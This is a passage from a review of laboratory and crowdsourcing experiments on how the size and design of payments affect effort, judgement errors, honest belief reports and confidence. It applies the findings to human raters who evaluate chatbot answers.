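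Camerer and Hogarth treat knowledge and skill as a kind of capital and effort as labour. Within an hour, a bonus can increase effort but can add very little knowledge or skill, so it should help mainly where effort is lacking. A count of results can also understate small benefits, because a modest improvement is often hard to distinguish from chance in an experiment with few participants. *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses* (Macera, 2025) cites a later review by Bandiera and colleagues of 17 laboratory and field studies. On average, introducing performance-based pay raised output by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker ahead of about 64% of those without it. This average compares having such pay with not having it, so experiments that vary the amount are needed to measure the effect of its size.

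### Very small payments

The best-known test of tiny payments is Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough* (1998; journal version 2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 was not offered any further payment, and the other three groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. At the lowest rate, a perfect score would have added only 5 shekels to the 60.

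| Payment per correct answer | Average score out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Students who earned 1 shekel per answer scored 50% higher than those who earned 0.1. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if pay made no difference, was 0.0004. Paying 3 shekels did not raise scores further, which fits the theory that extra money does not improve performance once people are trying as hard as they can.

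The famous finding that students offered a tiny payment did worse than unpaid students is much less certain. Its p-value was 0.09, so chance would produce such a gap about one time in eleven. Much of the gap came from students who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students on the tiny payment got nothing right, compared with four of the unpaid students. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the two groups averaged 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

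Scores also varied far more among students on the same pay than between the pay groups. In a reanalysis that Decision Science News quotes, Rydval and Ortmann found that the largest gap between two groups' median scores was 13 points. Within the 3-shekel group, the best and worst students were 34 points apart.

Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern among pairs of high-school students who collected door to door for charity. On average, pairs collected 239 shekels with no commission, 154 with a 1% commission, and 219 with a 10% commission. The drop from no commission to 1% was again only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

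Few people expected a drop in performance. In another part of the study, 53 students each earned 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave. They could keep all of it or pass on a tenth to the test-taker as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pass it on, which cost them money and, going by the scores above, would have lowered the test-taker's score.

Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, later tested for the same effect. They randomly assigned 278 students in Toulouse to different payments for answering 27 questions from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Students who received a flat €15 averaged 18.0 correct answers. Those who received €15 plus one cent per correct answer averaged 18.2, so this time the tiny payment did not visibly lower scores. A third group, which earned €1 per correct answer with no flat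 payment, averaged 19.4. That group spent significantly longer on the test, but its higher score could have been due to chance.

That study's cleanest comparison of reward sizes is between the €1 group and a group that earned one cent per answer. Neither group received a flat payment, and the rates differed by a factor of 100, yet the cent group still averaged 18.2. Dessí and Rustichini suggest that students cared about an unfamiliar IQ test for its own sake and were already trying hard. A second, shorter test, taken by 81 of the students, gave this explanation some support. Other participants set the students' pay for this test, and higher rates went with better scores, mainly among the more able. However, these participants offered more to students who had done well before, so pay in this round was not randomly assigned.

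In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested tiny payments on a much larger scale. They compared 18 ways of motivating people, including several rates of pay, on a button-pressing task. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018), almost 10,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, about 550 in each group. A very low piece rate did not crowd out effort, and with groups that size, a drop as large as the one in Haifa would have been easy to detect. Larger payments affected effort largely as standard economics predicts.

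Button-pressing needs no judgement, and few people would do it for pleasure, so participants may have had little motivation of their own for money to weaken. *Pay Enough* may still be right about tasks that people find interesting or feel obliged to do well. But its p-value of 0.09, the unchanged scores in Toulouse and the large study of button-pressing make it a poor basis for a general rule. These results suggest that a small bonus is more likely to have little effect than to make performance worse.

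The effect of a higher payment can also vary from person to person. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, an experiment with members of the general public, found that a small incentive worked as well as a large one on average, but the large incentive strongly reduced motivation among those who were most motivated to begin with. This result concerns motivation, which can fall without reducing accuracy.

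### Very large payments

In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (a 2005 paper published in 2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether large rewards make people perform worse. They ran the experiment in rural India, where a modest budget could cover rewards that were large for the participants. Each of the 87 participants played six games, with a maximum reward per game of 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on their group. The largest reward was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Participants received the full amount for a "very good" result, half for a "good" one and nothing for anything less.

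Participants in the 4-rupee group won 35% of the money available to them, those in the 40-rupee group won 37%, and those in the 400-rupee group won 20%. The 400-rupee group's share differed significantly from that of each other group (p < 0.001). The results for individual games were less uniform.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees | p-value, 400 rupees against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
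| Fitting metal pieces into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% | <0.001 |
| Repeating a sequence of lights | 48% | 47% | 24% | 0.004 |
| Recalling the last three digits read out | 54% | 55% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 43% | 27% | 16% | 0.008 |
| Throwing balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% | 0.76 |
| Rolling a ball up two rods | 23% | 22% | 10% | 0.09 |

*Percentages are shares of the maximum winnings.*

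Ariely and colleagues had expected large rewards to harm performance less in games of concentration than in games of creativity or movement, but they found no clear difference between the types. Each group had only 28 to 30 people, so the experiment could not precisely measure the effect on any one game. In the target game, for example, the group offered the most money won a larger share of its possible winnings than the group offered the least.

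A second experiment compared a task that required thought with one that required only physical effort. Twenty-four MIT students looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10, and also alternated between two keys as fast as they could. They did each task once for a maximum of about $30 and once for a maximum of about $300. At the higher stakes they pressed keys faster but won a smaller share of the money available for adding (p = 0.014). If choking explains this drop, it affected only the task that required thought.

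Pressure can also come from being watched. In a third experiment, at the University of Chicago, students had a minute to solve three anagrams and earned 33 cents for each one they solved. They solved an average of 1.16 when they worked privately and 0.67 when the others in the session watched. A rater whose employer reviews every decision might feel similar pressure, even at ordinary pay.

Macera repeated the adding task with 293 students at three Chilean universities. Each student did it for a lower payment and for one ten times as large, in random order. The lower payment was about $13 for solving 10 tables of numbers in four minutes, plus $1.60 for each further table, and the higher one could total about $300. Students with no special preparation solved an average of 6.18 tables at the lower payment and 0.36 fewer at the higher one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The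 standard error gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.9 tables to a gain of about 0.2, so the higher payment may still have reduced performance.

Half of these students did worse at the higher payment, and 40% did better. Macera takes this as evidence that people respond differently to high stakes. Some probably do, but many scores would differ between two four-minute rounds even if nobody cared about the money. The pay rule also weakened the incentive, because students earned nothing for fewer than 10 tables and only 16% reached 10 at the lower payment.

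Two changes made the larger payment helpful. Students who could practise for up to 20 minutes solved 9% more tables at the higher payment than at the lower one. Students recruited by a flyer asking for people who were fast at adding solved 12% more. Macera assigned the practice at random, so it probably caused the better response to the higher payment. The flyer attracted different people, but employers select people too. Working raters have usually both chosen the work and practised it, so choking in a first attempt at an unfamiliar game is weak evidence that experienced raters would choke.

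### Four judgement errors at 100 times the pay

None of these games involved weighing evidence, which is most of what raters do. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether very large rewards help people avoid four well-known errors of judgement. The 1,236 participants, all university students in Nairobi, first answered two questions about one error with no bonus, then two about a different error for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The experimenters picked one of the last two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. The larger bonus, about $130, was slightly more than the median participant's monthly income.

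The higher bonus made people try harder. They spent 39% longer on each question than with the standard bonus, an average of 72 extra seconds. Response times were about the same with the standard bonus as with no bonus. Every participant answered the questions without a bonus first, so only the comparison between the two bonuses was randomized.

**Base rates.** People often neglect how common something is when they interpret a piece of evidence. In one question, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, because far more of the positive results come from healthy women than from women with cancer. Most participants gave a much higher figure. A rater who trusted an automatic filter to flag harmful answers would make the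 same mistake. If 1% of answers are harmful and the filter has the same error rates as the test, about 92% of its flags are false alarms.

At standard pay, 11% of participants came within five percentage points of the correct answer to such questions. Multiplying the bonus by 100 made participants spend over two minutes longer, but the share who came that close fell slightly, to 8%. Rewriting the problem in whole numbers, such as 8 of every 10 women, and adding a diagram helped more than the larger bonus did, with 25% answering correctly at standard pay. Combining the new version with the larger bonus raised the share by about 8 more points, but this could have been chance.

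**Anchoring.** An anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates towards it, even when it is irrelevant to the question. Enke and colleagues gave each participant an arbitrary number near 20 or near 80, based on their phone number and birth year. They then asked, for instance, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and how many minutes it takes. At standard pay, each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points. At 100 times that pay, each extra point raised them by 0.51 points, and the difference between the two effects had a standard error of 0.08.

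A suggested score could act as an anchor whenever software shows it to raters before they give their own. This experiment suggests that a bonus would do little to reduce the anchor's effect, and hiding the suggestion until raters have answered seems a better remedy. But a suggestion from a good model contains useful information, so a rater who moves towards it is not always making a mistake.

**Checking a rule.** The Wason selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Participants saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and had to test the rule that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. They needed to turn over the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, which can't disprove the rule, and overlook the brown one. Similarly, a rater might have to check that all answers with medical advice recommend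 seeing a doctor. A rater who read only the answers that recommend seeing a doctor would miss every violation.

At standard pay, 19% of participants chose the right cards, compared with 14% when offered the larger bonus. In a version with the same logic but about enforcing a minimum drinking age, 59% were right at standard pay and 62% with the larger bonus. As with base rates, the wording affected accuracy more than the bonus did.

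The Cognitive Reflection Test measures reliance on intuition, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The right answer is 5. Relying on intuition was the only one of the four errors that the larger bonus clearly reduced. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

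| Question | Correct at standard pay | Change at 100 times the pay | Upper end of 95% interval | Extra time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, probabilities | 11% | −3 points | +4 points | 142 s |
| Base rates, whole numbers | 25% | +8 points | +18 points | 191 s |
| Rule checking, coloured cards | 19% | −5 points | +3 points | 52 s |
| Rule checking, drinking age | 59% | +3 points | +14 points | 29 s |
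| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +10 points | +18 points | 56 s |

The intervals around the averages rule out all but very small gains for the two abstract versions, but for the two easier versions, a gain as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test remains possible. It is therefore safer to conclude that money doesn't teach people a method they lack than to conclude that it never improves judgement.

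Enke and colleagues interpret the pattern in much the same way. More time can help with the bat-and-ball problem because a person can check the tempting answer and see that it is wrong, but it may not help someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. Across the questions, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers.

Participants also didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing. Their average confidence in their base-rate answers was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of those answers were wrong. Confidence rose very little, if at all, with the stakes. An employer could not have used these confidence ratings to find the mistakes at either level of pay.

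Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results. The researchers expected much larger effects than those observed, predicting on average that performance would improve by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

Earlier work gives mixed support to the one positive result. Enke and colleagues describe a study by Borghans and colleagues that paid people between €0.10 and €1 per correct answer on problems including the bat and ball. Pay improved scores on that question except when people had only 30 seconds to answer. A meta-analysis by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, covering 118 studies and almost 45,000 participants, found that paying people did not improve their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Time limits may be one reason the results vary. They could also matter in rating work, since raters offered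 a bonus for accuracy can't recheck their answers if the employer sets a pace that leaves no time to do so.

The studies in Nairobi and India both offered roughly a month's spending or income, but the students in Nairobi did not do significantly worse on any question. The participants in the two studies differed in education. The games in India also required speed or precision, while the students had 100 minutes to think, and none of them used all of it. People seem less likely to choke when they can work at their own pace.

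### From a laboratory session to a rating job

Higher pay can also change who takes a job, but laboratory experiments usually miss this effect because people sign up before they learn the stakes. Macera's study shows how much selection can matter. When both groups received the lower payment, students who had answered the flyer about adding solved 1.25 more tables than the others. Raising the others' pay tenfold was estimated to reduce the number they solved by less than a third of that amount.

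Laboratory sessions are also short. The Haifa test took 45 minutes, and students in Nairobi answered four questions. Even the unpaid students in Haifa got 28 questions right on average, perhaps because the test was new or they felt they owed the experimenter some effort. A rater who has compared chatbot answers all day for months may have neither motive. If so, these experiments understate how much raters on flat pay slack off and how much a bonus could improve their work.

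A longer job also gives people time to learn. A rater who expects months of bonuses for accuracy might take a course in probability, which isn't possible during a one-hour experiment. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, lasting rewards could increase capital (knowledge and skill) as well as labour (mental effort). The Nairobi experiment can't rule this out, because participants were told about the bonus when they got the question and had no chance to prepare.

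Participants had little to lose. The students in Nairobi kept 450 shillings for attending even if they got everything wrong, and those in Haifa kept their 60 shekels. The large prizes in India come closest to creating the pressure felt by a rater whose income depends on passing checks, but an unexpected chance to win a month's money may feel different from the threat of losing it.

In a school experiment by Levitt and colleagues, included in Enke and colleagues' review, a $20 reward improved test scores if pupils received it immediately. A $10 reward did not, and neither did rewards that came a month later. Doubling a bonus may therefore achieve little if raters have to wait weeks for it.

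Finally, every task in these experiments had a right answer or an exactly measurable score, but the open-ended comparisons that raters make often have neither.

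## Laboratory experiments on paying for honest beliefs and confidence

A rater who has formed a view of an item may still misreport it by hiding an unpopular opinion, claiming to be surer than they are, or giving the answer they think the employer wants. Payment might make reports more honest without making anyone try harder, so measuring this effect requires experiments different from those that measure effort. In some, researchers ask questions that people have a motive to answer dishonestly. In others, researchers tell participants the probability of an event and check whether they report the same number, a task that takes almost no effort.

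### Political loyalty and factual answers

Supporters of different parties often give different answers to factual questions. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes an American survey from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's Republican presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other strong Democrats may have been misinformed, or may have known the answer but not wanted to give Reagan credit.

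To find out which, Prior and colleagues asked national samples about current economic facts, such as the unemployment rate. In 2004 they offered a random share of 618 respondents $1 per correct answer. In 2008 they offered a third of 1,511 respondents $2 per correct answer and asked another third, without pay, to be as accurate as possible. Time limits made it hard to look up answers. Both the money and the unpaid request significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers, so many people must have known a less flattering answer or been able to work one out. The study tested the effect of offering a payment. The $1 and $2 rates can't be compared because they come from different years and partly different questions.

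*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) also found that small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Its first experiment compared unpaid respondents with others whose correct answers each raised their chance of winning a gift card in a raffle, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). In the second, respondents could also earn money by admitting that they did not know, though Priceonomics reports that this paid only a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

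Paying for "don't know" changes the rule for earning the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 60 cents and "don't know" earns 20. Someone who wants the highest average earnings should answer only if they are more than one-third sure. The cut-off is the same at $6 and $2 because it depends on the ratio of the two payments, but the larger payments increase the average loss from bluffing. An employer could use the same rule to discourage raters from guessing on items they can't judge.

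It is less clear that the paid answers were sincere. People are paid for matching the answer the payer counts as correct. Someone who distrusts government statistics could report the official unemployment rate to earn $2 without believing it. Prior and colleagues also point out that people trying to be accurate may overcorrect and give an answer too unfavourable to their own party.

Respondents who received the unpaid appeal had no money to gain by guessing the researchers' answer, but the wording still indicated which standard to use. It began by mentioning government statistics and explained that the researchers wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. These experiments show that much of the partisan gap is not a fixed difference in belief, but they can't show how much of the remaining agreement is sincere.

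This matters for feedback when the employer wants to know which of two answers people really prefer, because a larger bonus for matching the official answers to gold questions gives raters a stronger reason to hide their preferences. It matters less when raters have to apply a written policy on harmful content, since predicting the official answer is then part of the job.

### Telling people how honesty pays

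The quadratic scoring rule gives risk-averse people a reason to move their reports towards 50%. The binarized scoring rule removes this reason by paying people with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report their true belief, whatever their attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people behave this way. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students in Pittsburgh saw the probability that it had chosen red, for example 8 in 10. They then stated how likely red was. A student who reported a probability of $q$ had a chance of $1-(1-q)^2$ of winning $8 if the urn was red, and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. Students had the best chance of winning if they repeated the number on the screen.

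All the students learned that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The prize was the same for everyone, and only the explanation of the payment varied between groups of about 60.

| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all questions | Wrong reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance of winning | 22% | 20% |
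| Also how the procedure worked, without the odds | 25% | 28% |
| The exact odds, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 33% | 40% |
| The exact odds, without a calculator | 42% | 53% |

Showing students the exact odds nearly doubled the share of wrong reports. The wrong reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and more of them moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. Another group started without the odds, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their share of wrong reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

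The odds may explain this. When red has an 80% chance, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red but only 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. That may appeal to someone who wants protection against an unlucky draw, although it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. On an $8 prize, this one-percentage-point loss is worth 8 cents. Some students settled on reporting 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whatever the colour.

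Danz and colleagues did not vary the prize. With an $80 prize, the same misreport would cost 80 cents on average, which might persuade some people to be honest. But the screen would show the same percentages, so people drawn to the more even odds might still choose them. In a further test, 162 participants chose directly between such pairs of odds, without reporting a belief. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, which suggests confusion about the question was not the main problem.

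The explanation also affected beliefs that people had to form for themselves. In an online experiment, 142 students competed at doing sums and estimated their chances of ranking first in a group of four. Among those who did not see the odds, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A developer who shows raters the odds could likewise miss a real difference in confidence between two groups.

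*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This supports the original analysis but adds no new participants. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another method that in theory encourages truthful reports with simple, unpaid reports online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the paid methods did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

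Paying for confidence reports can still be worthwhile. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and truthful rules did better than other pay rules. They are uneasy about hiding the odds from participants and suggest asking for less precision instead. For example, an employer could ask a rater which outcome is most likely and pay if it happens. This gives less information than a percentage, but the rater can't hedge.

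### Confidence when more money is at stake

Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) varied the size of the payment in *Two sides of the same coin*. Participants in their four experiments briefly saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. They then saw how much money they could win or lose, and stated how confident they were in their choice, from 50% to 100%. Because they had already chosen, the money could not affect the choice, and accuracy did not change with the stakes.

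A matching rule rewarded participants for reporting their confidence honestly. The computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was higher than the participant's stated confidence, a lottery with that percentage chance of success decided the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome depended on whether the participant's choice was right. If the number was 80, someone who was 70% sure but claimed 90% would have to rely on their own answer instead of a lottery with an 80% chance of success.

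The first experiment, with 24 people, compared a possible gain of €1, a possible loss of €1 and no money at stake. With either a gain or a loss at stake, people's confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. But the possible gain also raised average confidence and the possible loss lowered it, a difference of about 4 percentage points. People were overconfident by 11 points with no money at stake, so the possible gain made their calibration worse. The possible loss improved it, but perhaps only by lowering confidence, which would make calibration worse in underconfident people.

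Two later experiments tested different amounts. One used stakes of 10 cents and €1, and the other used 10 cents, €1 and €2. Larger stakes did not detectably make confidence more informative. Lebreton and colleagues think most of this benefit comes from having any stake at all, but the experiments had 35 and 24 participants and could have missed a modest effect of size. The bias did depend on the amount. In the last experiment, each extra euro people could win raised their confidence by about 0.8 points, and each extra euro they could lose lowered it by about 1.2. Raising a possible gain from 10 cents to €2 would therefore add about 1.5 points of confidence without any gain in accuracy.

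The matching rule did little to discourage this. Lebreton and colleagues estimate that a €1 stake lowered an already overconfident participant's chance of winning by only 0.75 percentage points, which is worth less than a cent. As with the binarized rule, small departures from honesty reduce expected earnings very little.

In the second experiment, 21 people did the task both with payment for accurate confidence and with payment only for correct choices. The bias appeared under both rules, but confidence became more informative only when people were paid for its accuracy. An employer who pays a bonus for correct labels and also asks for confidence may therefore get higher confidence ratings that are no more informative.

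If the bonus is the same for every item, an employer can use gold questions to measure the average bias and subtract it. This is harder when bonuses differ between items. For example, if a developer offers a larger bonus for medical questions and gives more weight to labels that raters are confident about, the medical labels will gain weight partly because of the bonus.

Later work suggests that the bias is stronger when people judge their own decisions. Across four experiments, *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports that money distorted people's confidence in their own choices substantially more than their beliefs about hypotheses they had not chosen. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*. Having a second rater estimate the chance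 that the first was right might therefore help. But these experiments used simple perceptual tasks, and the result may not hold for labelling.

The gain in informativeness may not extend to other tasks either. *Reducing cheap talk?* tested in two memory experiments whether payment helps people predict which items they will remember. The results were inconsistent, and payment at most slightly improved people's ability to tell the items they would remember from those they would forget.

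### Judgements that nobody can check

All these pay rules need an outcome or a correct answer, whereas peer prediction needs only the reports of other raters. However, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment with peer prediction. Participants played a repeated game in real time. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from their sequence of reports and found that players coordinated on uninformative answers. The experiment tested the rule for earning the reward, so it does not show how the size of the reward affects coordination.

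Repeated play probably made coordination easier, since players could learn from earlier rounds. Raters who judge each item once, with a different anonymous partner each time, would have fewer chances to learn this way. But a strategy as simple as always choosing the first answer could spread through an online forum. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.

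In a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, participants answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. Answers that are more common than people predicted score higher. If 30% of participants agree with a statement but the typical prediction was 20%, agreeing scores $\log(0.30/0.20) \approx 0.41$, while disagreeing scores $\log(0.70/0.80) \approx -0.13$. The method relies on people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view. This tendency leads them to expect that their own opinion will be more common than others predict, and so that reporting it honestly will score well. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

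In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested this method in large online surveys, including some that asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls. They could not check any one person's report, but they knew what the overall results should look like if everyone was honest. They report that the method made answers more honest.

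It has done less well with opinions. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten sensitive statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". A control group received only the base payment. The other two groups read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top half would earn bonuses of up to £1. One of these groups received half of its possible bonus midway through the study, to build trust in the method.

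Neville and Williams expected the bonus to make people admit to more unpopular opinions, but the opposite happened. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in each of the other groups. The early payment made no clear difference. Participants who knew that an algorithm would judge their honesty may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted to see. Or the bonus may have worked by making people think more carefully and reject statements they would otherwise have accepted. There is no way to tell which group was more honest without knowing what participants really believed.

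The experiment varied whether people could earn a bonus and when they received it, but not how large it was. Neville and Williams suggest that £1 may have been too little to make honesty worthwhile, which could be tested with larger bonuses. The bonus groups also read about the algorithm, while the control group did not, so that message may have changed their answers more than the money did.

An earlier registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before data collection, also did not find the expected benefit. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods for encouraging people to answer honestly when nobody can verify their answers, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work. Most of these methods are so complex that researchers struggle to explain them to participants, and Lehmann suggests that simpler methods would be easier to test and use.

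## Pay experiments on crowdsourcing platforms

Researchers can use crowdsourcing platforms to test how pay affects people who came there to earn money. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an employer posts a task with a base payment, and workers choose tasks from a list. The employer then approves the work and pays for it, or rejects it, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Employers can also add bonuses. Workers can leave for another task at any time, so pay may affect who does the work and how much they do, as well as how well they do it.

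### Results that seemed to conflict

The early experiments mostly varied flat pay. Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers a fixed amount per task and let them do as many tasks as they wanted. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), workers on higher pay completed more tasks but did not do them better. Yin, Chen and Sun find this unsurprising because flat pay rewards speed more than care.

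Mason and Watts also asked workers what the task should have paid. They consistently named more than they had received, and those on higher pay named higher amounts. This looks like anchoring, with workers judging fair pay by the pay they were offered. If so, people on high and low pay feel about equally underpaid, and neither group has a special reason to take care.

Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) studied both pay and intrinsic motivation, and also found that higher pay did not improve quality. *Pay for Performance, Satisfaction and Retention in Longitudinal Crowdsourced Research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) reports that Buhrmester and colleagues compared payments of 5 and 50 cents for a survey, and that the data came in faster at the higher rate but were about as reliable.

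Experiments with performance-based pay have had conflicting results. Harris (2011) asked workers to judge how relevant résumés were to a job, and those with a financial incentive for quality spent longer and did better. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and found little difference in quality. Four of the schemes tied pay to quality. According to Ho and colleagues, the instructions for these four presented the money either as a reward for good work or as a penalty for bad work, and the researchers measured quality either against correct answers or by agreement with other workers. Only the penalty for disagreeing with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's. But the amount at stake was just 3 cents, on top of a base payment of 30 cents.

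Yin and colleagues tested bonuses that were large relative to base pay. In one task, workers had three minutes to click a green button that kept swapping places with a grey one, and they earned the bonus if they clicked it more than 400 times. In the other, workers earned the bonus by finding all five differences between two pictures. Each worker did one type of task twice in a row. Every task paid 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, and the researchers chose the bonuses at random when the worker arrived.

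Bonus size had no detectable effect on clicks, differences found or time spent among workers whose bonus stayed the same for both tasks (100 at each bonus level). The targets may partly explain this, since average clicks stayed below 360 and many workers therefore probably had little hope of earning a bonus of any size.

### When the bonus changes between tasks

The size of the bonus did matter when it changed between tasks. Yin and colleagues gave other groups of workers one bonus for the first task and a different one for the second. The table compares the change in these groups' results from the first task to the second with the change among workers who had a 4-cent bonus for both.

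| Bonus for first task, then second | Clicks | Picture differences found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents, then 8 | +28 | (+0.02) |
| 4 cents, then 16 | +47 | (+0.16) |
| 4 cents, then 32 | +49 | +0.30 |
| 8 cents, then 4 | (+28) | (−0.10) |
| 16 cents, then 4 | −38 | −0.31 |
| 32 cents, then 4 | −36 | −0.62 |

*Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In the last three rows, everyone had the same 4-cent bonus for the second task as the comparison group, but the results of workers who had just been offered 16 or 32 cents fell further. Yin and colleagues conclude that workers use the first bonus as an anchor for judging the second. Dislike of losses could also explain the falls.

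A raise was not clearly better than a high bonus from the start. Compared with workers who had the higher bonus for both tasks, those who received a raise improved significantly more in only one of six quality comparisons. The results exclude the roughly one in five workers who could not say afterwards whether their bonus had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. An employer can't exclude inattentive workers this way, so the average effect in practice would probably be smaller.

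An employer who pays raters more for difficult items might therefore get less careful work on the ordinary items that follow. Keeping the two kinds of item in separate batches, or giving them to different raters, might reduce this effect, but the experiment tested neither approach.

### Finding typos for an extra dollar

Ho and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out why earlier results disagreed. In the main task, workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 planted spelling mistakes. They had to give each mistake's line number and correct spelling. Everyone accepted the task for a base payment of 50 cents before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups, so differences in pay between groups could not affect who took the task.

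The first experiment had 1,000 participants. Some could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. They found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered only the base payment. Workers who received the extra $1 regardless of how many typos they found also found 1.3 more on average than the base-payment group.

The performance bonus cost less than the unconditional $1 bonus because fewer than half of the workers earned it. Average pay was $0.97 per worker with the performance bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one. The employer paid about 36 cents for each additional typo found with the performance bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

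Both improvements may have been due to chance. The p-values were 0.042 for the performance bonus and 0.036 for the unconditional one, but these came from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting them above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The later experiments strengthen the case for an effect.

The unconditional dollar may have worked because workers feared their work would be rejected, a possibility that Ho and colleagues' model allows. To test this, the researchers told half of the workers that finding a single typo was enough to receive the base payment. The first typo was near the top of the article, so this took almost no effort. With this guarantee, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos, and those who received the dollar unconditionally found 1.3 fewer. The guarantee had no significant effect on workers who were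 trying to earn the performance bonus.

Fear of rejection explains this well, but the wording may also have mattered, because an employer who asks for one typo may seem to have low standards. A second experiment, with 585 workers, kept the bonus at $1, changed only the target, and found a similar effect of wording.

| Target for the $1 bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 5 typos | 1.9 fewer typos than with the 25% target |
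| 25% of the typos others found | 1.1 more than with no bonus (p = 0.082) |
| 75% of the typos others found | 1.2 more than with no bonus (p = 0.049) |
| All the typos others found | Not significantly different from no bonus or the 75% target |

With 20 typos in the article, 25% is at most five, so the first two targets were nearly the same. But workers did not know how many typos there were, so those with the 25% target may have kept looking because they couldn't tell when they had found enough. Workers who were told to find five found about 0.8 fewer typos than those with no bonus, so offering a dollar for an easy, explicit target may be worse than offering no bonus. An employer who pays a bonus for passing hidden checks might also do better not to reveal the exact pass mark.

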